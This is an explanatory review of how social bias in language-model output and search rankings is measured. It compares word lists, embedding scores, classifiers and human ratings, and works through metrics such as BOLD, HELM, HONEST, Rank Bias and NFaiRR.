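# Word Lists, Embeddings and Human Judgement in Measuring Social Bias in Generated and Ranked Text

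## What word-matching metrics measure and what people judge

In research on language technology, social bias means the skewed, stereotyped or demeaning treatment of a social group, either in text that a model writes or in the results that a search engine ranks. There is too much of this text for people to read, so researchers try to score it automatically, and many of their tests count words. A researcher makes a lexicon, a fixed list of words that supposedly signal a group, a stereotype, an emotion or an insult, and a program computes a score from how often those words occur. These lexicon-based metrics are easy to run, and anyone can check how a score was computed. But researchers use them as a substitute for the judgements people make by reading the text, and the scores can differ from those judgements.

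*Social Bias Frames* (2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners take this to imply that women are less qualified, because of the phrase about standards and what they assume about the speaker's reasons. A program that searches for words on a list of insults finds none, since every word is polite. A program that counts gendered terms (words in a lexicon that refer to women or men) finds one, "women", and would find the same one in "we should hire more women".

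The remark does harm through portrayal, which researchers call representational harm. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) gives the association of Muslims with violence as another example. It distinguishes this from allocational harm, where a system costs people an opportunity, and from psychological harm such as stereotype threat, the strain of risking confirmation of a stereotype about one's own group. The recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and abandoned in 2018 is an example of allocational harm. According to *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), it ranked female candidates below male ones. It penalised CVs that contained the word "women's" and CVs that lacked words more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed". A lexicon of gendered terms would probably not include "executed". Word counts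 may therefore help measure portrayal, but measuring allocational harm in hiring requires data on who was hired.

### How BLEU and ROUGE score a text

Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem earlier, when measuring quality rather than bias, and documented it unusually well. Their best-known shortcut is BLEU, introduced in 2002, and ROUGE is its counterpart for summaries. Both are n-gram metrics, which count the runs of n words that a machine's text shares with a reference text written by a person.

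BLEU is built on precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A program works this out separately for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, and gives no extra credit for repeating a word more often than a reference contains it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

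The brevity penalty (BP) is needed because precision alone favours short output. If an eight-word reference contains "the minister" and the machine's text is only "the minister", both words match and so does the pair. BP equals 1 when the machine's text is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the machine's text. Here BP is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. In practice, BP applies to a whole test set rather than to each sentence.

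ROUGE-1, the simplest form of ROUGE, instead measures recall, which is the share of the reference's words that appear in the machine's text. This suits summaries, because the usual worry is that they leave out something important.

Suppose the reference reads "the minister will skip the meeting on friday". One system produces "the minister will attend the meeting on friday", which is wrong. Another produces "the minister is staying away from the talks on friday", which is a good paraphrase.

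| | Wrong ("will attend") | Right ("is staying away from") |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Pairs that match | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Triples that match | 3 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs of four that match | 1 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0 |
| BLEU with words and pairs only | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The score is zero partly because only one sentence is being scored, so a single row with no matches makes the whole product zero. In a large test set, some longer runs nearly always match. But without the longer runs, the wrong sentence still ranks above the right one, and ROUGE ranks them the same way. The wrong sentence scores higher because it differs from the reference by only one word, even though that word changes the meaning.

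Additional references help, but only with the synonyms that their writers happen to use. BLEU also does not require sensible word order. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the example of a translation of 18 words and punctuation marks, in which ten pairs of adjacent items match a reference. Cutting the translation wherever a pair fails to match leaves pieces that can be rearranged into at least 40,320 orders without lowering the score. One of these orders begins "which will he was, when taken". For some longer sentences, the number of possible orders exceeds 10^73.

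### The record against human ratings

Researchers kept using BLEU because its scores seemed to agree with people's judgements. They usually test this agreement with correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit on the other explains. Papineni and colleagues reported in the original BLEU paper that BLEU scores correlated with human judgements of five Chinese-to-English translation systems.

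The evidence on summaries was more mixed from the start. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (Lin and Hovy, 2002) found encouraging correlations between a BLEU-like overlap score and human judgements, but also low agreement among the people whose judgements were meant to be the standard. *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Lin and Hovy, 2003) reported that single-word overlap tracked human evaluations surprisingly well, while applying BLEU directly did not always give good results.

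A clear early counterexample came from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the US standards agency. Human judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared a sentence from that entry with one from the system that BLEU ranked second. The two sentences had about the same number of matching n-grams, but two judges scored the first 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy (how much of the reference's content survives) and the second 3 and 2. The higher-scoring sentence had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", a similar meaning with no words in common.

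R² between BLEU and adequacy was 0.14 across all seven entries and 0.87 without the outlier. With only seven points, one can change the result this much, but the outlier was also produced differently from the rest. English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the output, whereas the other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same text. BLEU may therefore rank similar systems well but fail when a different kind of system is included. A follow-up test supported this. Three judges rated English translations of 300 French sentences, and BLEU scored an older rule-based system far too low relative to statistical ones.

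By 2022, the organisers of the metrics competition at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, had put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their findings, one of a series of such reports that *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites. They recommended neural metrics, and later comparisons mostly support this advice. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the learned metrics MetricX and COMET agreed best with human rankings, although neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for Spanish into Esperanto and correlated moderately with human judgements for Esperanto into Spanish.

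There are exceptions, chiefly in languages with little training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their use) instead of their spelling, barely separated three systems for Fongbe. Its scores ran from 0.832 to 0.884, while human scores ran from 1.03 to 2.20. BLEU ranked the same systems in the same order as people did, but with only three systems that could easily be luck, and for Hausa it swapped two of them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a related difficulty with translation from English into Bhojpuri. Two of its newer metrics, one of them a prompted GPT-4.1, had a correlation of −0.008 with each other, and the organisers used chrF++ instead, which counts matching character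 sequences.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that prompted large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, while older metrics with a reference text did better on individual segments. This difference matters for measuring bias too, because a score can be right on average and still be a poor guide to any single passage. People still evaluate the systems in the 2026 translation task (WMT, 2026).

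### Where the analogy with bias lexicons holds

A bias lexicon, like BLEU, matches the spelling of words. It does not count an insinuation that contains no listed word, much as BLEU gives no credit for a paraphrase that is missing from the references. Both also tend to weight all matches equally, so a passing "he" can count as much as a "he" at the centre of a stereotype. To this extent, BLEU's record in machine translation is a fair warning about bias lexicons, and word counts should work best on texts that resemble each other.

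The analogy is weaker when it comes to the reference. BLEU compares a text with another text that somebody wrote as a good answer, whereas a bias lexicon relies on a proportion that its designer regards as unbiased, often without stating it. Bommasani and Liang make this reference explicit by defining social bias as the divergence between the associations found in a text and a set of reference associations. Suppose "scientist" occurs with male terms in 30 passages and with female terms in 10, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. For these same passages, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when measured against an even split, but 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 when measured against a workforce that is 70% male.

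That choice is a value judgement that users of the metric need to know about. Delobelle and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a bias measure should state and justify its ideal result. They reviewed 146 papers that proposed such measures and found that basic information, such as a measure's purpose and reliability, was often unclear or missing.

Human judgements of fairness also differ from human judgements of translation. A judge can compare a translation with a reference and decide how much of the meaning survived. Judges differ on the answer, as Lin and Hovy found for summaries, but they are answering roughly the same question. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Two raters may therefore read a passage in the same way and still disagree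 about whether it is unfair.

People probably disagree more about unfairness than about fluency, but the evidence is indirect. Bommasani and Liang asked five language-technology researchers which gender, if either, each of 40 short contexts associated with a profession. Their agreement was 0.79 on kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, asked crowdworkers whether search results were biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral, agreement was 0.575. The studies used different texts and raters, so the gap is only suggestive, and neither study asked about fluency.

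The most encouraging result for word counts also comes from the narrower question. Bommasani and Liang compared an automatic count with human labels for eight professions in English Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.898 with three-sentence contexts and 0.731 with single sentences. But two of the eight were "businessman" and "businesswoman", which include the gender in the word, and the researchers chose the other six for their strong gender stereotypes. These eight easy cases, limited to binary gender in English, show that counting can identify which gender a text links to a job, but not that it can identify what readers find unfair.

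### Construct validity and agreement beyond chance

Social scientists have long worked with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach apply social science's vocabulary for measuring them to fairness research. The construct is the idea being measured, and the operationalisation is the observable things and the formula that stand in for it. Construct validity is how well the resulting measurement captures the concept it is named after, which is always a matter of degree.

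A count of gendered terms could mislead by measuring something that only correlates with unfair treatment. Software that American hospitals use to pick patients for extra support failed in a similar way. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but they predicted the costs of care instead. Costs rise with need, but also with access to care, and Black patients had cost less than other patients with the same needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

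Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. For a count of gendered terms they come down to roughly these questions.

| Aspect | Question about the count |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to someone who reads the texts? |
| Content | Does the count cover what the concept includes, insinuation for instance, and leave out what it does not? |
| Convergent | Do the scores move with other, already validated measures of the same bias? |
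| Discriminant | Do they stay apart from unrelated things, such as a passage's topic? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the count itself does not use? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support hypotheses about bias that researchers have good reason to hold? |
| Consequential | What happens once people start acting on the scores? |

The convergent test can mislead, because two counts from overlapping lexicons will agree whether or not either is any good. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives false confidence. Bommasani and Liang provide an example for the consequential question. They checked eight attempts to remove bias from word embeddings and found that all eight improved the score their designers had targeted, but only one reduced bias on Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

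Validity is also separate from reliability, which means getting the same result again from the same input. A fixed lexicon is trivially reliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. A lexicon that misses insinuation misses it every time, so running it over more text will not average out the error.

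A comparison with human ratings bears on several rows of the table. When the ratings are numbers, correlation will do. When they are categories, the obvious figure is accuracy, the share of cases where the metric and the people agree, and it misleads whenever one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The figures of 0.79 and 0.575 above are values of Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea to more than two raters.

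Mousavian and colleagues had crowdworkers label 893 English passages from search results, with three people to a passage and a majority vote. The crowdworkers judged 636 passages neutral and 257 biased towards men or women. The researchers compared these labels with a neutrality score, which measures how evenly a passage's gendered terms are split between the groups on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated anything below 1 as not neutral. They report an accuracy of 78% and a kappa of 0.39. Those figures and the totals are enough to work out the four cells of a table comparing the human labels with the score's.

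| | People: neutral | People: biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count: neutral | 600 | 157 | 757 |
| Word count: not neutral | 36 | 100 | 136 |
| Total | 636 | 257 | 893 |

Observed agreement is (600 + 100) / 893, or 0.784. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the agreement expected if the word-count labels and the human labels were assigned at random, with each set keeping its own totals. Both labels would be "neutral" with probability 757/893 × 636/893, about 0.604, and both would be "not neutral" with probability 136/893 × 257/893, about 0.044. These add up to a $p_e$ of 0.648, so kappa is (0.784 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 0.39.

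A program that called every passage neutral would be right 71% of the time and have a kappa of 0, so the word count's accuracy of 78% is a small gain. It mostly erred by missing bias, flagging 100 of the 257 passages that people considered biased and passing the other 157 as neutral. If anything, the comparison favoured the word count, because the researchers modelled the crowdworkers' instructions on a prompt whose first criterion is how often gender-specific terms occur.

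## Scoring bias in generated text with word lists

OpenAI tested its 2020 language model GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it openings such as "The [occupation] was a" and comparing how likely male and female words were to come next. According to *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), male words were more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. Later tests have the model write whole sentences or stories, then count the male and female words in them.

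### From prompts to a score

To measure bias in generated text with a word list, a researcher chooses prompts, has the model respond to them, matches the output against the list, totals the matches for each group and compares the totals with a target.

Prompts can be artificial or natural. HONEST, a test for hurtful completions, inserts 28 identity terms, half male and half female, into 15 templates such as "The [identity term] is known for", which gives 420 prompts (*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, 2025). *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses 23,679 sentence openings of six to nine words from English Wikipedia, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks that people actually give to chatbots. It asks for bedtime stories, user personas and short lessons for English learners, each about a person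 in one of 40 occupations.

Models choose words partly at random, so a single response to a prompt is weak evidence about the model's bias. Lum and colleagues generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, depending on the model.

The usual target is an even split between groups. Dhamala and colleagues compared their models' text with the Wikipedia sentences that the prompts came from, but caution against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, because its text is skewed in similar ways.

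### Counting who a text mentions

The simplest score in BOLD counts nine male words (he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys) and nine female counterparts in each text. A text is labelled male if male words outnumber female ones, female if female words outnumber male ones, and neutral if it contains neither. The researcher then compares how many texts received each label, for instance among texts about nursing.

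*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the benchmark HELM, pools the words from all texts instead. Its first measure, demographic representation, shows how evenly the groups' words occur. If $n_a$ is the number of words for group a across all the texts, and there are k groups, then

$$\text{representation bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\frac{n_a}{\sum_b n_b}-\frac{1}{k}\right|$$

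With two groups, the first measure runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when only one group appears. The second measure, stereotypical association, applies the same formula only to texts that contain a particular word, such as the name of a profession. *CLEVA* (2023), a Chinese benchmark that reuses both measures, explains that the final figure is an average over all the professions or adjectives on a list.

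HELM comes with an example of four generated sentences, which BOLD's shorter list can score too.

| Sentence, in outline | Words that HELM counts | BOLD's label |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician leaves his door open so that he can get back in | his, he | Male |
| A mathematician wins the Fields Medal for his work | his | Male |
| Students wait for a mathematician and prepare for her lecture | her | Female |
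| A father, son and daughter play soccer | father, son, daughter | Neutral |

HELM counts five male words and two female ones, so representation bias is ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|), or 0.214. Three male words and one female word occur in sentences with "mathematician", so the association score for that word is 0.25. BOLD's plain count gives two male texts, one female and one neutral. Its list has no family words, so the fourth sentence is the neutral one, although it contains three of the seven words HELM counts.

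The two methods would differ more on longer texts. If the first sentence continued for a paragraph with ten more uses of "he", HELM's total would become 15 to 2 and its representation bias would rise to 0.38, while BOLD's labels would stay the same. This is because HELM pools words across texts, which gives longer texts more influence, while BOLD counts each labelled text equally.

HELM's association score also ignores direction. If three of the four words had been female, "mathematician" would still score 0.25, so a model that reverses a stereotype gets the same score as one that repeats it. Other co-occurrence scores keep the direction. Bordia and Bowman's 2019 measure, which inspired HELM's, divides a word's probability near female terms by its probability near male terms and takes the logarithm of the result. If "brilliant" makes up 0.1% of the words near female terms and 0.3% near male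 terms, its score is log(0.1/0.3), or about −1.1, and the minus sign shows a male association.

Lum and colleagues separated these ideas into three scores. They labelled each text by its pronouns, dropped texts without any, and calculated the shares of male and female texts for each occupation. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the two shares. Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share, so opposite gaps cancel out. Stereotype is the average of the share that matches the occupation's real-world majority gender minus the share that does not. If a model makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, its skew is 0, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 1, the worst possible.

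They then checked whether short artificial tests predict these scores in realistic tasks. Of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all three short tests. But it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of score and realistic task, while a model picked at random would be least biased in three on average. The three realistic tasks also did not agree well with each other. These results cover few models and only one kind of bias, but they suggest that a word count describes a model's behaviour on a particular task and may not describe the model in general.

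### Scoring words that only hint at gender

A list of pronouns misses words that suggest a gender indirectly. Dhamala and colleagues therefore built a second kind of score from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector (the list of numbers) for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a gender direction, $g$. Each word's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector, $w_i$, and that direction:

$$b_i=\frac{w_i\cdot g}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

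The score is near 1 for strongly female words, near −1 for strongly male ones and near 0 for neutral ones. The researchers used an embedding that others had already adjusted to reduce gender stereotypes about professions. Otherwise, the word "nurse" alone might have made a text count as female.

Most words in any text are neutral, so a simple average would hide the few that are not. BOLD offers two alternatives. Gender-Max takes the score of the single most gendered word, and Gender-Wavg weights each word by the size of its score:

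$$\text{Gender-Wavg}=\frac{\sum_i \text{sgn}(b_i)\,b_i^2}{\sum_i |b_i|}$$

If a ten-word text has one word at −0.6 and nine at 0.02, the simple average is −0.04, which looks neutral. Gender-Wavg is −0.46 and Gender-Max is −0.6. Both label the text male, because the cut-offs are −0.25 for male and 0.25 for female.

The choice of score can reverse a finding. Dhamala and colleagues had the model BERT write 3,009 texts about jobs in the arts and entertainment. Gender-Max labelled 133 of them male and 153 female, while the plain count labelled 104 male and 68 female. A researcher could report that these texts lean towards women using Gender-Max, or towards men using the plain count. For science and technology, all three scores label far more texts male than female. The plain count, for example, labelled 127 of GPT-2's texts male and 17 female.

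### Counting insults, moods and traits

Other lexicons cover how a text describes people. HONEST uses HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of offensive and hurtful words, and reports the share of completions that contain one:

$$\text{HONEST}=\frac{\text{completions with a HurtLex word}}{\text{prompts}\times\text{completions per prompt}}$$

With 420 prompts and five completions each, 42 hurtful completions out of 2,100 would give a score of 0.02. This score measures how hurtful the model's output is overall. To measure bias, a researcher has to compute the score separately for the male and female identity terms and compare the results.

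Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because a longer completion has more chances to include a listed word even if the text is no more hostile. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) scored one-word completions from nine models, with up to 20 completions per prompt. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of models for writing code, allowed each completion up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Scandinavian study also warns that HONEST can miss subtle and implicit offence, so it adds a toxicity classifier.

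Sentiment lexicons record how pleasant or unpleasant words are. VADER, a popular one, combines the ratings of a text's words, adjusts them with rules about context and returns a score from −1 to 1. Dhamala and colleagues counted texts scoring at least 0.5 as positive and those scoring −0.5 or lower as negative. Among texts that began with actors' names, 6.9% of those about men and 4.7% of those about women were negative. The shares of positive texts, 17.0% for men and 17.8% for women, did not differ significantly.

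These figures seem to show a mild bias against men, but sentiment depends on what happens in a text as well as on how the writer treats the person. The team's instructions to human labellers gave a plain report of a death from lung cancer as an example of negative sentiment. The team also ran a classifier trained on human labels of regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a person or group. It rated a larger share of texts positive for men than for women in all six sources (Wikipedia and five model settings), which differs from the impression the lexicon gave.

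For recommendation letters, researchers have used odds ratios. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had ChatGPT write letters for men and women. If a word occurs $m$ times among $M$ adjectives in men's letters and $f$ times among $F$ adjectives in women's letters, then

$$\text{OR}=\frac{m/(M-m)}{f/(F-f)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of men's letters. If "confident" occurs 12 times per 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 6 times per 1,000 in women's, the odds ratio is about 2.

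The title comes from two letters that ChatGPT wrote with almost no information about the candidates. It called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader". The researchers grouped the words in 120 such letters into nine categories because counts for single words were too small. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, which describe people as assertive or in charge, and 0.91 for communal words, which describe them as warm or helpful. It was 1.07 for leadership words and 1.00 for professional words. All nine ratios are close to 1 and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

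They also ranked single words by odds ratio in thousands of longer letters based on biographies. The lists include plausible stereotypes, such as "warm" for women, but also "weekly" for women and "orange" for men. Odds ratios can be large for rare words, so someone still has to read the list and decide which differences matter.

### What BOLD's crowdworkers confirmed

BOLD has the most detailed check against human judgement of these tests. Dhamala and colleagues showed crowdworkers 1,020 texts about professions and asked whether each conveyed a male, female or neutral gender. Crowdworkers also labelled another 1,960 texts for sentiment. At least three people labelled each text, and the team kept only labels that a majority agreed on. The 50 workers came from the United States, Great Britain and India.

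We can use the published accuracy, precision and recall to estimate how often the workers chose each label, then calculate kappa from those estimates.

| | Plain count | Gender-Wavg | Gender-Max | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| Accuracy of always giving the workers' commonest label | about 46% | about 46% | about 46% | about 76% |
| Kappa, worked out from the published figures | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
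| Rank correlation with the workers' labels | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

All three gender scores matched the workers' judgements well, and the embedding versions did slightly better than the plain count. When the plain count labelled a text male or female, the workers agreed at least 96% of the time, but they saw a gender in 40% of the texts it labelled neutral. The embedding scores more often labelled a text male when the workers considered it neutral.

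VADER's accuracy was 81%, only about five percentage points better than calling every text neutral. More than half of the texts it labelled negative did not seem negative to the crowdworkers. The team also used word ratings to score texts for emotions such as joy and fear, but the three crowdworker experiments covered only gender, sentiment and toxicity.

One reason to be cautious about the high gender figures is that the sample differed from the full collection. The workers saw a gender in nearly 80% of the sampled texts, whereas Gender-Max labelled only 6.6% of all the profession texts male or female. Gender-Max also wrongly gave a gender to 23% of the sampled texts that people considered neutral. If it had done so across the full collection, it would have flagged over a fifth of all texts. The sample must therefore have contained many more gendered texts and unusually difficult neutral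 ones, so its error rates do not carry over to the full collection.

More importantly, the workers judged which gender a text conveyed, not whether it was biased. The team had replaced the names of professions with "XYZ" to keep the workers' own prejudices out. This made sense for judging gender, but it removed the link between gender and job that would make a text stereotypical. When Mousavian and colleagues asked people whether passages were biased, the word count's kappa was only 0.39. The two studies used different texts, lists and raters, but we would expect this gap if word lists detect gender better than bias.

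### String matching against a trained classifier

The main alternative to a word list is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) compared how well the two methods distinguished agentic from communal language. They had ChatGPT write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Two people then checked the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous sentences. On 373 test sentences, matching against published lists of agentic and communal words was right 46.65% of the time, while a fine-tuned BERT classifier was right 91.69% of the time.

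The word lists scored far lower, but their 46.65% is exactly the share of communal sentences in the test set (174 of 373). The other published scores for string matching are also exactly what a program would get by calling every sentence communal. The most likely explanation is that the lists matched few or no words and the program fell back on a default label. If so, the experiment shows that the lists had very poor coverage of these sentences, but gives little evidence of how often a match is correct.

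The classifier also had an advantage because its training sentences came from the same source as the test sentences, and ChatGPT's intended label counted as one of the three votes that decided the correct label. An earlier agency classifier, which Wan and colleagues had trained on different ChatGPT text, scored only 66% on the same test. A sentiment classifier scored 52%, slightly worse than labelling every sentence agentic, which fits the view that sounding positive is different from sounding agentic.

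Even so, a trained classifier is probably better for a trait like agency, which people can express in so many ways that no list is likely to cover them all. Wan and Chang print one pair of biographies that differ visibly in agency, yet string matching finds no agentic or communal words in either.

### Stereotypes made of compliments

Scoring bias with lexicons of insults and unpleasant words relies on harmful text sounding negative. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) tested models whose stereotypes mostly sounded like praise. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." and collected 2,700 self-descriptions, or personas, covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

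They then looked for each group's distinctive words without using a fixed lexicon. Their method compares a group's personas with those of a default group that English texts often leave unlabelled, such as white people for race and men for gender. It computes a log-odds ratio for each word, similar to the measure for recommendation letters but with a correction for rare words, and keeps only the words with a statistically significant difference. For a group such as Asian women, a word has to distinguish their personas from those of white people and also from those of men.

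The words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and for Black women "strength" and "resilience". VADER rated none of the distinctive words as negative. The personas as a whole averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, close to the maximum of 1. Judged by sentiment alone, these texts would look harmless or even flattering.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise still does harm because it reduces members of a group to a few fixed traits. The image of the strong Black woman, for example, can make hardship seem normal. They base this argument on their own reading and on earlier social science, and did not ask readers to judge the personas. Some people may find "resilience" a fair compliment. But the results show that a sentiment score near 1 is not evidence that stereotypes are absent.

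Counting stereotypes instead of insults also gave misleading results. When measured with published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the Black stereotype words than its Black personas did. This happened because the list included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 readily used for white men, while openly hostile words such as "violent" and "lazy" never appeared in the personas.

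### When a word list is enough

Cheng and colleagues could find the cause of that failure by looking up which words had matched, whereas an odd result from a classifier is much harder to trace. Anyone can also rerun the count with a different list if the generated texts are public, as HELM's are.

Word lists also take little work to set up. Wan and Chang needed 3,724 labelled sentences to build and test a classifier for a single trait in English. BOLD's plain count needs 18 words and no training, and its results closely matched human judgements of which gender a text conveys. A short list of pronouns and family words is probably adequate for questions such as whether a model's stories about engineers mostly feature men, at least for binary gender in English, though the answer can still depend on which words are on the list.

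Researchers still use lists in this way. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness research, includes HELM's two counts and HONEST. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) combined two published lists of gendered terms to edit 8,992 real letters for applicants to an American medical training programme. They replaced male words with female ones, then trained classifiers to guess each applicant's gender from the edited text. The best classifier was 68% accurate, which they take as a sign that subtler cues survived. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have done as well, and accuracy alone does not show that any cues were left.

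Some researchers now measure agency with classifiers instead of word lists. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) applied Wan and Chang's classifier to career plans that 123 students wrote about fictional graduates. They subtracted the average share of agentic sentences in plans about women from the average share in plans about men. The gap was 0.117 when students wrote without AI, 0.032 with a neutral writing assistant and 0.242 with an assistant instructed to follow gender stereotypes. The classifier's 92% accuracy may not hold for student essays, because they differ from the ChatGPT paraphrases it was trained on.

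## Scoring gender bias in ranked lists with word counts

A search engine's ranking determines which passages people see first. To score the results for gender bias, researchers count the gendered terms in each passage and combine the counts across the list. They usually apply a position discount, a weight that decreases down the list because readers pay less attention to lower results. The four main scores combine the counts differently, so the same list can be perfectly fair by one score and completely unfair by another.

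Most of this research uses MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million English passages with queries that people typed into a search engine. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, had crowdworkers mark which queries refer to gender and kept 1,765 that do not. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, narrowed these down to 215 for which two researchers agreed that biased results would be socially problematic. One is "when do babies start eating whole foods", because results that mention only mothers could reinforce the belief that looking after children is women's work. The studies treat gender as binary.

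### Rank Bias and Average Rank Bias

Rekabsaz and Schedl proposed two scores. Rank Bias (RaB) is the average gap between male and female terms in the top t results. If $m(d_i)$ and $f(d_i)$ measure the male and female terms in the passage at rank i, then

$$\text{RaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(m(d_i)-f(d_i)\big)$$

A positive score means that the list leans male, and a negative score means that it leans female. Later papers use the sign inconsistently. *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula as female minus male but describes positive scores as leaning male. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) also gives the formula as female minus male.

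RaB gives every rank the same weight. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes RaB for the first result alone, then for the first two, and so on, and averages these values:

$$\text{ARaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x$$

The top passage is included in all of these averages, so in a list of ten it has 29% of the total weight and the tenth passage has 1%.

Both scores come in two versions. In the yes/no version, $m(d)$ is 1 if the passage contains any male term and 0 otherwise. A passage with nine male terms and one female term therefore counts as balanced. The term-frequency version is meant to reflect how often each word occurs:

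$$m(d)=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{male list}}\log \#(w,d)$$

Here $\#(w,d)$ is the number of times word w occurs in passage d. The formula takes the logarithm of this raw count, so a word that occurs once adds log 1, which is 0, and a word that does not occur adds log 0, which is undefined. Afzali and colleagues sum only over words that occur, which avoids the undefined values but still gives single occurrences no weight. A passage with "he", "him" and "man" once each would score 0, the same as a passage with no gendered words, while a passage with "he" twice would score 0.69.

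Adding 1 to each count before taking the logarithm would solve both problems. The published scores come from code that may differ from the printed formula, so anyone reproducing or comparing term-frequency scores should first check how the code treats counts of 0 and 1. The yes/no version does not have this difficulty.

A list is fair under RaB when its male and female passages cancel out. ARaB also requires them to cancel out near the top. Researchers then average the signed scores over all queries, so a male-leaning list for one query can also offset a female-leaning list for another.

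### NFaiRR

Rekabsaz and colleagues replaced the signed gap with a score for each passage. Their neutrality score compares the passage's gendered terms with an even split. If a passage has M male and F female terms, then

$$\omega(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M+F\le\tau\\[4pt] 1-\left|\dfrac{M}{M+F}-\dfrac12\right|-\left|\dfrac{F}{M+F}-\dfrac12\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With two groups, the score is twice the less common gender's share of the gendered terms. A passage with six female terms and four male ones scores 0.8, and a passage with terms for only one gender scores 0.

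The threshold τ is meant to reduce noise. Rekabsaz and colleagues set it to 1, so a passage with a single "he" scores 1, which is fully neutral, and a second "he" drops the score to 0. Klasnja and colleagues print the condition as "less than τ" instead of "at most τ", which, with a threshold of 1, would give the passage with a single "he" a score of 0.

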